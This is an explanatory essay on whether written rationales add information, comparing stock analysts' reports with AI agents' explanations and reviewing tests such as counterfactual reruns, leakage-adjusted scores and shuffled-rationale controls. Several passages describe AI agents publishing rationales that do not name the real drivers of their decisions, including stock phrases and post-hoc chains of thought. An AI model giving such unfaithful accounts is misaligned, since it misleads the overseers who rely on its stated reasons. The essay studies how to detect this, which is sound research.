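# Do the written rationales attached to automated decisions carry real information? Evidence from analysts' reports and AI agents

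## Analysts' reports and AI agents' rationales: what is being compared

A rationale is the written reason that a person or machine publishes with a decision. Stock analysts have published rationales with their ratings for decades. An analyst advises investors to buy or hold a share, for example, and explains why in several pages. An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model (LLM), that takes actions such as placing a trade or removing a post. Many agents now publish a few sentences of explanation with each action.

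It is an open question how much readers learn from a written rationale. It may contain facts that the decision alone does not, or it may add no information. Economists have long studied this question for analysts' reports, and they can check the text against share prices. Work on machine rationales is only a few years old, so researchers in that field can learn from the economists' methods and mistakes. The comparison needs some care because analysts and agents publish different things, and because "informative" has two meanings, and a rationale can be informative in one sense but not the other.

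### The analyst's report

Most of the research concerns sell-side analysts, who work for brokers and recommend shares to the brokers' clients. *Analyzing Analyst Recommendations*, a 2010 investor alert from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), distinguishes them from buy-side analysts, who advise the fund manager that employs them, and independent analysts, who work outside the firms that bring companies' shares to market and often sell their research by subscription.

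Brokers usually give sell-side reports away. They earn money from them indirectly, through commission when clients trade with them and sometimes through fees when the company under review hires their investment bank, which is a much-studied conflict of interest. EU law made investment firms pay for research separately from trading, the supply of research kept shrinking, and a 2024 directive gave firms more freedom to pay for the two together, according to a Council of the EU document. The new rules were due to apply from 6 June 2026, according to a law firm's briefing, McCann FitzGerald's *The Long and Winding Road (Back) to Bundling* (2026). British firms have had a similar choice since 1 August 2024, as JD Supra's *UK allows bundled payments for third-party research and trading commissions* explains.

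Asquith, Mikhail and Au's *Information Content of Equity Analyst Reports* (2003) provides the first detailed inventory of what the reports contain. They collected 1,126 reports from 1997 to 1999 and coded each one by hand for 30 pieces of data. The 56 analysts worked at 11 investment banks, and all had earned a first-team place in the magazine *Institutional Investor*'s annual ranking, so they were leading analysts and may not resemble average ones.

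A typical report leads with three numbers or labels, the summary measures. One is the recommendation, which sits on a five-step scale from strong buy to strong sell, at least on paper. Analysts used the two selling steps in 0.5% of the reports. Strong buys made up 30.8%, buys 40.0% and holds 28.7%, and about two-thirds of all reports merely repeated the analyst's previous rating. A five-step scale on which nearly everything lands on three steps, and which mostly stays put, leaves a lot for the text to do. (The labels also vary from firm to firm, and the SEC advises investors to look up each firm's definitions.)

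Almost every report also has an earnings forecast, which is the profit per share that the analyst expects. Forecasts for the current year appeared in 99.1% of reports, and forecasts for at least one later year in 95.3%. The remaining summary measure, the target price, is the share price that the analyst expects, usually within twelve months. Only 72.6% of reports gave one. Analysts mostly left it out when they had little good to report. More than nine in ten buy and strong buy reports included a target price, compared with 11.1% of repeated holds. Of the downgrades without one, 62.8% followed a report that had included it.

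The rest of the report is the rationale. Asquith and colleagues sorted the analysts' arguments under fourteen headings, such as revenue growth, new products, management, competition and risk, and noted whether the remarks under each were favourable or unfavourable. Only 34 reports offered no justification. The valuation behind the ratings tends to be simple. Nearly every analyst cited an earnings multiple, which expresses a company's price as a multiple of its annual profit. Just 12.8% used any form of discounted cash flow, the textbook method of adding up a company's expected future cash and counting later cash for less. Forecasts of the full income statement appeared in 28.5% of reports and of the balance sheet in 5.1%, so much of the case for a rating rests on the written argument.

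US rules shape what analysts write in their reports. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. To count as a research report under its rule *2241. Research Analysts and Research Reports*, a document must analyse shares and give enough information to base an investment decision on. A short notice of a changed rating does not count if it directs readers to the full report. Any rating or target price needs a reasonable basis, a clear explanation of the valuation method and a fair presentation of the risks. The SEC's *Regulation Analyst Certification* of 2003 requires analysts to certify that the report accurately reflects their personal views and to disclose any pay tied to the recommendation. Neither rule requires analysts to list the facts that would have changed their minds.

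### The agent's output

AI agents vary more than analysts' reports do, so a worked case helps. Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, built a simulated share market and filled it with AI traders, in the simplest sessions 20 agents running on one and the same LLM. Trading lasts 20 rounds, after three for practice. For each agent a round goes like this:

1. The agent receives its inputs: past prices and trading volumes, its own earlier trades, and its current cash and shares.
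2. It updates two private text files, one with plans for the coming rounds and one with observations and lessons from past ones.
3. It forecasts the share price for the current round and for two, five and ten rounds ahead.
4. It submits orders to buy or sell, each with a price and a quantity.

The files pass from round to round and serve as the agent's memory. They are also a chain of thought, which is text that a language model writes before its answer. But the files are private, so these agents publish no reasons for their actions.

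In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026), three agents, each with some private information, trade a contract that pays 1 if the answer to a question is yes and 0 if it is no. They write notes that only their own future selves will see, and in some of the markets they can also post public comments, so a single trade can come with both a private and a public text. In 99% of markets, the public comments were on average much shorter than the private notes and quite different in content.

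A full record includes the inputs, the chain of thought, the action and the published rationale. Someone outside the system usually gets only the action and the rationale.

The rationale may come before the action or after it, and the order matters. Write $x$ for the inputs, $t$ for the text and $y$ for the decision. A model that writes first and decides second samples from

$$p(t, y \mid x) = p(t \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, t),$$

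which is how *CRAFT* (2026), a paper on AI in future mobile networks, sets out chain-of-thought reasoning. For a model that decides first, the product is $p(y \mid x)\, p(t \mid x, y)$. As algebra the two products describe the same joint distribution, so everything hangs on which sequence the machine actually runs. If the decision came first, the text cannot have influenced it. If the text came first, it *can* have, and *CRAFT* is careful to put it no more strongly than that.

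A rationale written before a decision may still have no effect on it. If $p(y \mid x, t)$ is the same for every text $t$, the writing made no difference, even though it came first. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) gives evidence of something close to this. On some reasoning tasks, a simple probe of the model's internal activations can predict the final answer before the model has written any of its reasoning. Systems that use voting are another difficult case. They sample several chains of thought and act on the majority answer. No single chain produced that decision, so any chain the operator publishes is at best a representative example.

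### Information about the world and information about the decider

Take a buy rating and the page of text beneath it. A reader might want to know whether the share will rise, which is a question about the world. The same reader might want to know what would have changed the rating, which is a question about the decider. A factor that would have changed the decision had it been different is a decision driver, and the faithfulness of a rationale is the degree to which it names the drivers. Text can be excellent on the company and worthless on the drivers, or the reverse. Four invented cases, all about buy decisions on the shares of a company that makes industrial pumps:

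- An analyst writes that the order book is full until next autumn, thanks to one large water utility, and that the rating depends on that contract. The order book is as described, and few investors knew. When the utility cancels, the analyst downgrades. The text informed readers about the company and about the analyst.
- Another analyst gives the same accurate account of the order book, but would have kept the buy rating with the order book half empty, because the bank upstairs hopes to handle the company's next share issue. Readers learn something true about pumps and nothing about what holds the rating up.
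- An AI agent buys and publishes the reason that the price has risen three rounds in a row. Its operator reruns it with a falling price, and it sells. The rationale was faithful. It was also useless to anyone wondering about the company, since everybody could already see the price and, in this market, past rises predict nothing.
- A second agent buys and cites "strong fundamentals and attractive upside". It attaches that phrase to every purchase. What actually tipped the decision was that the pump maker came first in the list of companies it received.

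The case of the hopeful bank has real relatives. Lofchie, in *SEC Sanctions Research Analyst for Reg AC Certification Violation*, describes an analyst who kept a "BUY" rating to protect relations with the company's management, while expressing the view in private that the company deserved a downgrade. The SEC suspended the analyst for a year and imposed a $100,000 fine. (The analyst neither admitted nor denied the findings, Compliance Week reported.)

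The two questions need different evidence. Later prices and profits can show that a text told readers something about the company, and formal methods can measure how much information it added beyond the rating. Neither can show what led to the analyst's decision. To find that out, someone has to change a fact and see whether the decision changes, or find a case where events changed the fact.

Information about the decider can also be information about the world, because the decider is part of it. Asquith and colleagues found that share prices tend to fall around downgrades, so an investor who knows what would make a prominent analyst downgrade a stock also knows something about where its price might go. But the investor can profit from that without learning anything about pumps.

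In a related argument about LLMs that comment on people's choices, Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, distinguishes between predicting a choice, giving a plausible account of it, and explaining it. Explaining is the hardest, because the account has to track whatever produced the choice, and a system can do the first two without doing the third. Wang also points out that a model's text could be faithful to the model's own computation and still wrong about the person. In that setting the person's mind is the "world" and the model is the decider, so whether the text is faithful to the decider and whether it is right about the world are separate questions, as they are with pumps.

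### Likenesses and differences

Analysts and agents have enough in common to make the comparison worth trying:

- The decision is often coarse. Analysts in practice use three ratings, and a content moderation agent may have only "remove" and "leave up". (Trading agents that set their own prices and quantities have more room.)
- Free text comes with it, and the writer has wide latitude over what to put in and what to leave out.
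- There is an audience. FINRA's definition of a research report even excludes anything that goes to fewer than 15 people.
- The writer is under some pressure to please. Analysts depend on company managers for information and on their employer for a bonus. LLMs pick up a version of this in training, when developers ask people to rate a model's answers and then reinforce the ones that score well. Raters may well give good marks to an explanation that merely sounds sensible.

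Analysts and AI agents are also alike in that a mismatch between their stated reasons and what drove their decisions doesn't by itself show deceit. Wang cites psychological experiments in which people gave convincing reasons for choices that the experimenters had secretly switched. An analyst who is wrong about what drove a rating may likewise be sincere.

The differences are at least as large:

- Anyone with access to an agent can run it again on a counterfactual case, a version of the original with some facts changed. The position paper *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a check along these lines: take the factors that the chain of thought presented as decisive, alter them, and see whether the model behaves as the text implies. Nobody can do quite this to an analyst, who would remember the first version. (An LLM's output can vary between runs on identical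 inputs, so a single rerun proves little.)
- An operator can store every word an agent writes, private notes included. Analysts' private opinions come to light mainly when a regulator goes looking.
- Analysts have careers. FINRA's rule tells brokers to consider, when they review an analyst's pay, how the recommended shares went on to perform. An agent has no career to protect, though training on rewards has shaped what it writes. Ouyang and Sui offered their agents 5 extra units of cash for each accurate price forecast, a bonus that no agent will ever spend.
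- Thousands of agents may share one underlying model. Robinhood, a large American retail broker, announced in May 2026 that customers could connect their own AI agents to their accounts, as Galanis notes, and many of those agents will presumably run on the same few LLMs. If twenty analysts independently give the same reason for buying a share, that is some evidence for the reason. Twenty agents on one model might be closer to a single opinion printed twenty times.

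## How to test whether text adds anything to the decision

Suppose two readers see the same buy rating on the pump maker and know the same public facts, but only one also has the page of reasons. If that reader predicts better, the page contained incremental information, meaning information that the decision and the known facts did not already supply. Nearly every test of a rationale, whether written by a person or a machine, is a version of this comparison.

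### The nested comparison

In this test, $Y$ stands for whatever the reader wants to predict, $D$ for the published decision, $X$ for the facts already known, and $T$ for the text.

1. Choose $Y$.
2. Build a predictor that sees only $D$ and $X$. This is the baseline.
3. Build another that sees $D$, $X$ and $T$.
4. Score both on cases that neither has met before, and subtract.

Statisticians call this comparison nested because the larger predictor has all the baseline's inputs plus the text. Testing on cases that weren't used to fit the model matters more than usual here, because text adds so many inputs. Lv (2025), in *The Value of Information from Sell-side Analysts*, turns each report into 5,120 numbers. A model with that many inputs can closely match past share prices by chance, so Lv fits it on earlier years and tests it on later ones.

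Information theory has a name for the quantity that the subtraction estimates, conditional mutual information:

$$I(T;Y \mid D,X) = H(Y \mid D,X) - H(Y \mid D,X,T)$$

$H$ is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. The vertical bar means "given", so $H(Y \mid D,X)$ is the uncertainty about the outcome $Y$ that remains once a reader knows the decision $D$ and the facts $X$, and $H(Y \mid D,X,T)$ is what remains once the reader also has the text $T$. $I$ is the difference between the two. It measures the connection between the text and the outcome, which the semicolon separates.

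Let $Y$ be whether the analyst downgrades the pump maker within a year. Suppose the rating and the public facts put the probability of a downgrade at 50%, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Suppose also that reading the text always moves that probability to 90% or 10%, and that these new probabilities are accurate. About 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the text added about 0.53 bits of information.

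If a reader could work out the text from the decision and the known facts, $I$ is zero, however good the prose. It is also zero if $Y$ is $D$, since a reader who knows the decision has nothing left to predict. Much of the trouble in research on machine rationales came from testing how well the text predicted the decision it explained.

### Information that a reader can use

Conditional mutual information assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this problem using the example of intercepted coded messages. The messages carry a great deal of information about the enemy's plans under the standard definition, because such a reader could break the code, but anyone else learns nothing from them.

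Their remedy is to fix in advance the set of predictors that a reader could plausibly use. They call the set $\mathcal{V}$, and they measure uncertainty by how well the best predictor in the set can do:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid C) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[c](y)\big]$$

Here $C$ is whatever the reader sees, and $f[c](y)$ is the probability that predictor $f$, having seen $c$, gave to what actually happened. A low probability for the true outcome means a large penalty. $\mathbb{E}$ averages the penalty over cases, and $\inf$ picks out the lowest average that any predictor in the set can reach. *Conditional probing* (2021) extends the idea to gains over a baseline, which for a rationale gives

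$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(T \to Y \mid D,X) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid D,X) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid D,X,T)$$

This is V-information, or usable information. The arrow replaces the semicolon because the measure has a direction. As *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out, $T$ may make $Y$ easy to predict even when $Y$ is little help in predicting $T$.

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, the formula gives ordinary mutual information. If it contains only linear regressions with a fixed spread of errors, Xu and colleagues show that the result is R², the share of variation explained, multiplied by the variance of the outcome. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) explains that the conditional version then becomes a gain in R². So an economist who reports that text raised R² and a computer scientist who reports V-information are running the same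 test with different choices of $\mathcal{V}$.

Processing can increase usable information, even though it can't increase information in the ordinary sense. Decoding a message, for example, adds nothing to its contents but lets the recipient read it. A rationale can likewise help readers who already had access to every fact in it, by supplying some of the reasoning they would otherwise have to do themselves.

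V-information is never negative in theory, because Xu and colleagues require that a predictor be able to ignore its extra input, but real estimates sometimes fall below zero. A predictor fitted on limited data may pick up noise from the text, and an LLM given a misleading rationale may follow it.

### Three things to predict

If $Y$ is **a later event**, such as a price move or next year's profit, the test measures whether the text adds information about the world, not about the decider. For analysts' reports, the test regresses share returns on the analyst's revised numbers, then on the numbers and the text together. In Lv's data, adding the text raised out-of-sample R² from 9.01% to 12.28%. For an AI agent that publishes forecasts, $Y$ would be whether the event occurred, $D$ the agent's stated probability, and $X$ the news available that morning.

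Text can add information even to an honest probability. A reader who gets 70% from each of two forecasters can't tell from the numbers whether they relied on the same facts. In the model of *Tell Me Why* (2025), rationales let each expert see the new evidence that every earlier expert contributed and combine it without counting any of it twice.

One test is whether the text helps predict the decider's own next decision. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Multidimensional Views Behind Target-Price Revisions*, used 41,640 reports by one global broker on US-listed companies to try to predict whether the broker's next report on the same company would raise, cut or keep the target price. Their baseline used the size of the current revision and the company's sector. To turn the text into data, an LLM read each report with the company's name and all wording about the target price masked, and scored it from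 −3 to +3 on ten questions, such as expected earnings growth and competitive position. Kim and Lim tested the predictor on each quarter after fitting it on the previous three years.

They scored the predictor by AUC, which for raises is the chance that it ranks a report that preceded a raise above one that preceded no change. Guessing gives 0.5. Adding the text scores increased AUC from 0.621 to 0.640 for raises and from 0.579 to 0.612 for cuts, so the reports contained some warning of the next move, but not much.

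The size of the gain depended on the method used to analyze the text. On the same masked reports, the sentiment classifier FinBERT added 0.001 to the figure for raises, and counts of positive, negative and uncertain words from a financial dictionary added 0.006. BGE-M3, a model that turns text into 1,024 numbers meant to capture its meaning, added 0.037. A researcher who used only FinBERT might have concluded that the reports contained no information about the next raise.

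Predicting a decision-maker's next decision from the text reveals something about the decision-maker, but it does not isolate what drove the decision. If a report mentions a thinning order book and the analyst later cuts the target price, the reason may have been the order book or the fall in the share price that came with it.

The test on AI agents has the same weakness. Ouyang and Sui counted buying and selling words in their traders' private files and found that the balance predicted each agent's next forecast and order. They conclude that the text causally drives trading. The regression can't show that, because rising prices could produce both the words and the order. A plan to buy is also more like an early announcement of the decision than a reason for it.

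**The decision on a counterfactual case.** This choice of $Y$ bears most directly on faithfulness. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) ask a model for a judgment, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and an explanation. Another LLM, the predictor, receives the patient, the answer and an altered patient who differs in one or two recorded features. It predicts the model's answer for the altered patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The model then answers for the altered patient, and the experimenters compare the predictor's accuracy with and without the explanation. In the notation above, $X$ is the pair of patients, $D$ is the original answer and $Y$ is the model's answer for the altered patient.

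*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) includes an experiment that shows what a useful explanation would look like. In 26 of 30 attempts, Google's model Gemma 3 misdescribed the range of numbers that a short piece of code could return. When the labels on the code's two inputs were changed from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", with the arithmetic untouched, the model made the mistake only once in 30 attempts. An explanation that identified the labels as the cause would have let a reader predict this. To allow for variation between runs, Karvonen and colleagues count an edit as changing the behaviour only if it changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 50 percentage points.

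The experimenter must also keep the format of the question fixed. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) reports that, in an experiment on affordable housing, asking models for a rationale before the answer changed between a fifth and more than a third of their choices. If an agent explains itself on the original case but only gives an answer on the altered one, the change in format, rather than the altered fact, may explain a changed decision.

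With analysts, researchers have to wait for events to change the facts. They could collect buy ratings that rest on a named condition, such as the pump maker's contract with the water utility, and select those where the condition later failed. They could then compare these analysts with others who had the same rating on the same company but gave other reasons. Everyone might downgrade a pump maker that has lost its largest customer, so the test is whether those who cited the contract do so sooner or more often. This test is weaker than a rerun because events seldom change one fact at a time.

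### How text gets credit it has not earned

The best-known fault is label leakage, where the text restates the decision. Early tests of machine rationales measured how well a predictor could recover the model's answer from the case, with and without the rationale. A rationale that names the answer passes such a test easily. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) estimated that explanations written by people reveal the answer about 85% of the time in a set of commonsense questions and about 97% in a set of exercises on whether one sentence follows from another.

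Their correction sorts explanations by whether a predictor can name the answer from the explanation alone. It then works out the average gain in accuracy within each group, $G_1$ for the explanations that leak and $G_0$ for those that do not, and gives the groups equal weight:

$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(G_0 + G_1)$$

Giving the leaking and non-leaking groups equal weight is a problem when nearly every explanation leaks. At a leakage rate of 97%, the remaining 3% of explanations supply half the score, and if every explanation leaks, the score is undefined, as Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) note in *RORA*.

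In *REV*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022) built an empty rationale that only joins the question to the answer ("Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator") and gave a real rationale credit only for the usable information it added. But the empty rationale contains the answer, so there may be almost no uncertainty left for a real one to remove.

Jiang and colleagues instead use a small model to find the words that reveal the answer, generate versions of the rationale with those words changed to fit each possible answer, and train the evaluator to disregard them. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the leakage-adjusted score had been higher for empty rationales (0.131) than for facts that people had supplied (0.024). The new score reversed the order, with 0.043 for the empty rationales and 0.115 for the facts. Adding the answer to the facts barely changed the new score.

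A simpler way to avoid leakage is to predict something other than the decision and include the decision in the baseline. Text that only restates the decision then adds no predictive power. Leakage can still occur if the baseline records the decision too coarsely. If $D$ is just "buy" and the text reads "our top pick of the year", the text reports a stronger decision without giving a reason for it. The baseline should therefore include the analyst's target price and forecasts or, for an agent, the size of the order.

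Text that repeats public facts gets undeserved credit if the baseline $X$ leaves those facts out. For example, a trading agent might quote the morning's headlines in every rationale. If $X$ doesn't include the headlines, the rationales will look informative even though they add nothing for someone who has read the news. Lv adds the company's latest earnings call to the comparison for this reason. No list of known facts is complete, though, so a positive result shows only that the text adds something beyond the facts the tester thought to include.

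A weak baseline makes the text look more informative than it is, even when the omitted variable seems minor. In Kim and Lim's data, the current revision alone gave an AUC of 0.557 for raises, and adding the company's sector increased it to 0.621. That gain is larger than any the text added afterwards. If they had left the sector out, the gain would have been attributed to the reports, since even a masked report would almost always reveal the company's sector.

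The measured gain also depends on how good the predictor is. Mayne and colleagues looked at altered cases where the model had kept its answer. Their five predictors wrongly expected the answer to change in 17% to 39% of these cases without the explanation, and in 12% to 20% with it. Part of the gain therefore came from reducing the predictors' tendency to expect too many changes, which a line of advice might also have done. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that explanations improved a weaker predictor's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15.

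Some predictors barely use the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, asked LLMs to predict the output of text classifiers and found that they mostly seemed to solve the classification task themselves. One remedy is to hide the category names, so that "surgeon" becomes "Class_0", but then an explanation can score well by revealing which category each label stands for. A mock explanation that did only this beat all the other concept-based explanations they tested. The researchers recommend including such a mock explanation in the test to detect this problem. They also recommend including many cases where the classifier is wrong, because a predictor can't match the classifier's output in those cases by solving the task correctly.

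### Control conditions

**A shuffled rationale.** The tester gives each case a rationale that belongs to another case. If the score holds up, the content of the particular rationale was not responsible for it. Niu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Staged Semantic Distillation*, trained a small model to imitate 200 LLM traders in a simulated market. A version that used written analyses and reasons, in numerical form, predicted buying and selling 2.2 percentage points better than one trained without them. It looked like a gain from text. Then they shuffled the texts, and in another run replaced them all with a constant, and the gain survived both times. It came from the training procedure that accompanied the text. (The content did matter in a separate test, where the small model received the trader's actual analysis for the day.)

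It is reassuring when accuracy falls to chance on shuffled pairs. In *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026), a classifier had to match rationales to one of eight claims, and shuffling the pairs reduced its accuracy to roughly one in eight.

Shuffling rationales across the whole sample makes the control too easy to beat, because a rationale for selling will contradict a decision to buy. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), rationales from unrelated datasets consistently hurt performance, while those from the same dataset had mixed effects, perhaps because they still carried hints about the task. A fairer shuffle swaps rationales between similar cases with the same decision, so that a decision to buy a pump maker's stock gets the rationale for buying a valve maker's. Length can also sway a reader, and *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) controls for it with filler of exactly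 the same length, including random words and a single repeated sentence.

**An outsider's rationale.** A different model sees the same case and decision and writes its own justification. Mayne and colleagues took these justifications from models of other families that had given the same answer. The outside model has no access to the decider, so its text contains nothing beyond $D$, $X$ and its general knowledge. It may still help the predictor by pointing out which features usually matter. Any further improvement from the agent's own rationale comes from what only the agent supplied. The same control would work for analysts. An LLM could write the case for a buy rating from public filings, and the analyst's text would have to improve prediction more than the LLM's does.

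**Removal of stock phrases.** Lv trained a classifier to remove boilerplate such as brokers' standard disclosures, and in a separate check deleted every number from the reports. For an agent, the tester could list the phrases that recur across its rationales, such as "strong fundamentals and attractive upside", delete them and score again. The score should usually change little. If it drops, the phrases carried information, perhaps because the agent uses them only when its forecast is high.

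### A worked example

An agent decides loan applications and publishes its reasons. Testers alter 100 applications and ask a predictor how the agent will decide each one.

| What the predictor sees besides the two applications | Right out of 100 | Gain | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original decision | 70 | – | – |
| The decision and the agent's rationale | 79 | 9 | 30% |
| The decision and an outsider's rationale | 76 | 6 | 20% |

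The simulatability gain is 79 − 70 = 9 percentage points. A predictor that starts at 70 can improve by 30 at most, so Mayne and colleagues divide by that headroom:

$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}} = \frac{0.79 - 0.70}{1 - 0.70} = \frac{9}{30} = 30\%$$

$A$ is the predictor's accuracy with or without the rationale. The rationale has, on balance, removed 30% of the predictor's errors.

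Dividing by the headroom makes different agents easier to compare, but it also makes the score sensitive to small changes when the baseline is high. If the baseline had been 95 right out of 100, the headroom would be 5, and one extra success would add 20 percentage points to the normalised gain. The score can also fall when the rationale is no worse. *Self-CTRL* (2026) describes training that made a model's behaviour easier to predict without its explanations, from 73.0% to 78.5%, which left less room for the explanations to improve predictions.

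Perfect prediction may also be impossible. When Niu and colleagues asked an LLM trader to decide again on the same information, it repeated its decision about 94% of the time if it kept its written analysis, but only 79% if it had to write a new one. If randomness meant that even an ideal predictor of the loan agent would get only 94 right, the headroom would be 24 and the normalised gain 9/24, or 37.5%.

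The outsider's text accounts for 6 of the 9 points, which leaves 3 for the agent's own rationale. Those 3 points measure what only the agent could supply, so they can understate how faithful the rationale is. If the agent truthfully reports that income determined the decision, and the outsider guesses the same, the agent's rationale is faithful but adds no points.

Three points out of 100 cases is also very little evidence. Both rationales face the same applications, so only the cases where they lead to different results count. Say there are 13 of these, and the predictor was right with the agent's text in 8 and with the outsider's in 5. The standard error of the difference, in percentage points, is

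$$\sqrt{(8+5) - \frac{(8-5)^2}{100}} \approx 3.6$$

and the 95% interval runs from about −4 to +10. McNemar's test, which *What Do Rationales Communicate?* (2026) uses for paired comparisons of this kind, treats the 13 cases as coin tosses. A fair coin gives a split at least as uneven as 8 to 5 about 58% of the time. Even if the rationales had disagreed in only three cases and the agent's had won all three, a coin would match that a quarter of the time. No pattern of results with a 3-point lead in 100 cases could settle the matter.

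The evidence for the 9-point gain is stronger. If the agent's rationale corrected 12 predictions and made 3 correct ones wrong, a split at least that uneven in either direction would occur by chance only about 3.5% of the time.

The testers would need about 1,100 altered cases to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real 3-point lead, if disagreements were as common as in the example. Mayne and colleagues used 7,000. They needed a large number because their models' own explanations beat outsiders' by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of *normalised* gain, which is roughly one case in a hundred with a headroom of 30.

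Those cases should come from many different originals. Ten altered versions of one application share one rationale, so if it happens to be good, the predictor will do well on all ten. Niu and colleagues allow for this kind of dependence when they calculate their margins of error by resampling whole groups of decisions, where each group covers one day and one share index.

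## Theory: why published reasons can be uninformative

If a test finds that an analyst's text adds nothing to the rating, the analyst may have had nothing to add, or may have had useful information that never reached readers. Economists have modeled the second case, and in some of their models it happens even though nobody wants to deceive anyone. The people in these models only act or send a short message, so applying the models to written rationales takes an extra step of inference.

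### A cascade of buy ratings

In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) set out to explain how a crowd can settle on the wrong choice when everyone in it reasons well. The simplest version of their model makes these assumptions:

- An option is good or bad, with equal probability.
- Each person receives a private signal about it, which is right with a fixed probability above one half. Given the truth, the signals are independent.
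- People choose one after another. Each sees all the earlier choices, but not the signals behind them.
- Everyone wants only to choose correctly, and nobody gains by conforming.
- Anyone who is exactly torn tosses a coin.

Suppose Ada, Ben and Cara rate the pump maker in that order, and their signals are each right 70% of the time. Ada has only her own signal to go on, so Ben can infer from her "buy" that it was favourable. If his own signal is favourable too, he rates the share a buy. If it is unfavourable, it cancels Ada's and he tosses a coin.

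Ben also publishes a "buy". Cara's signal is "sell". Two buys in a row have these probabilities:

$$P(\text{two buys} \mid \text{good}) = 0.7 \times (0.7 + 0.3 \times \tfrac{1}{2}) = 0.595$$

$$P(\text{two buys} \mid \text{bad}) = 0.3 \times (0.3 + 0.7 \times \tfrac{1}{2}) = 0.195$$

Bayes' rule combines them with her own signal. The equal starting odds cancel, which leaves

$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{two buys, sell signal}) = \frac{0.595 \times 0.3}{0.595 \times 0.3 + 0.195 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.1785}{0.315} \approx 0.57$$

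So Cara rates the share a buy, against her own evidence. Her signal cancels Ada's, and Ben's rating then favours a buy because it more likely came from a buy signal than from a coin flip. With a buy signal she would have reached 88% and published the same rating, so Dan, who comes next, learns nothing about her signal from her rating. He and everyone after him are in the same position she was in.

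This is an informational cascade. If each person's private signal is right 70% of the time, the formula that Bikhchandani and colleagues derive gives about a 25% chance that the crowd settles on the bad option. A thousand analysts, each with their own evidence, would then be right about 75% of the time, barely better than the 70% for one analyst alone.

The result depends on people having only a few options to choose from. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a proof that when people can choose from a continuous range of actions, their behaviour generally converges on the right one. An analyst's target price could therefore convey some of the information that a three-level rating leaves out.

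### What an honest reason would change

Suppose Cara publishes her "buy" and adds that her colleagues' ratings persuaded her, although her own calls to distributors suggested weak orders. Dan now knows that her signal was unfavourable. If his is too, he puts the chance that the share is good at 36% and rates it a sell. Without her note, he would have put it at 57% and followed the others. His rating depends on his own evidence again, so the cascade has broken.

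Cara's rating adds zero bits of incremental information about the share, and her note adds about 0.09. That is a small amount, but it would accumulate over many notes. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), a survey by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, describes how people who can see every earlier signal eventually settle on the correct choice.

Ben's reasons would also have helped Cara, because honest reasons can either break a consensus or confirm it. If he had admitted that his evidence was unfavourable and that he had tossed a coin, her estimate would have been 30% and she would have sold. If he had described favourable evidence, her estimate would have been 70% and she would have bought with better grounds.

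Even rare disclosures make a difference. Bikhchandani and colleagues' original paper works through a case with signals that are right 75% of the time, in which someone occasionally makes one extra signal public. With no such releases, the thousandth person is in a correct cascade 81% of the time. One release per thousand people, on average, raises that to 86%, and ten raise it to 98%. (More information isn't always better, though. A very noisy announcement before anyone has chosen can leave some people worse off, because it makes the early choices less revealing.)

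Bikhchandani and colleagues grant that conversation would lead everyone to the right answer if it were credible and took no effort or expense. In their model, Cara has no reason to withhold her note. But what she says becomes less reliable when she cares about something besides being right.

### Caring about reputation

*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) describes managers who ignore their own information and copy others to protect their standing in the labour market. Two managers invest in turn. Each is either smart, with an informative signal, or dumb, with a signal that is pure noise, and neither knows which. Employers see what both managers did and how the investment turned out, then revise their opinion of each manager's ability. The managers care only about that opinion. Smart managers tend to get the same signal, even when it is wrong, so different decisions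 suggest that at least one manager is dumb, which gives the second manager a motive to copy the first.

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on that paper, show that agreement among the smart isn't necessary, except in a special case. The following example has independent signals and fits their conditions. A share has a 55% chance of rising, and investors who buy it gain 1 if it rises and lose 2 if it falls. Ada's signal is favourable, which raises the chance to 74% and makes the share worth buying. Ben's signal is unfavourable and cancels hers, so the chance returns to 55% and buying loses 0.35 on average. His clients would want to know that. But the market will think well of an analyst whose signal seems to have matched the outcome, and the share is still more likely to rise than fall. If the market takes a buy rating as evidence of a favourable signal, publishing a buy rating is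 better for Ben's reputation.

Cara thought the share was probably good, and she could have mentioned her contrary evidence without hurting herself. But Ben knows that his rating is bad advice, and mentioning his real evidence would give him away. He would presumably write what an analyst with a favourable signal would have written, so readers would get a plausible argument for buying that leaves out what he found.

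Similar incentives can distort earnings forecasts. Trueman (1994), in *Analyst Forecasts and Herding Behavior*, models analysts whose pay depends on how able their clients think they are. In the model, analysts release forecasts that are closer than their information justifies to prior expectations and to the forecasts other analysts have already announced.

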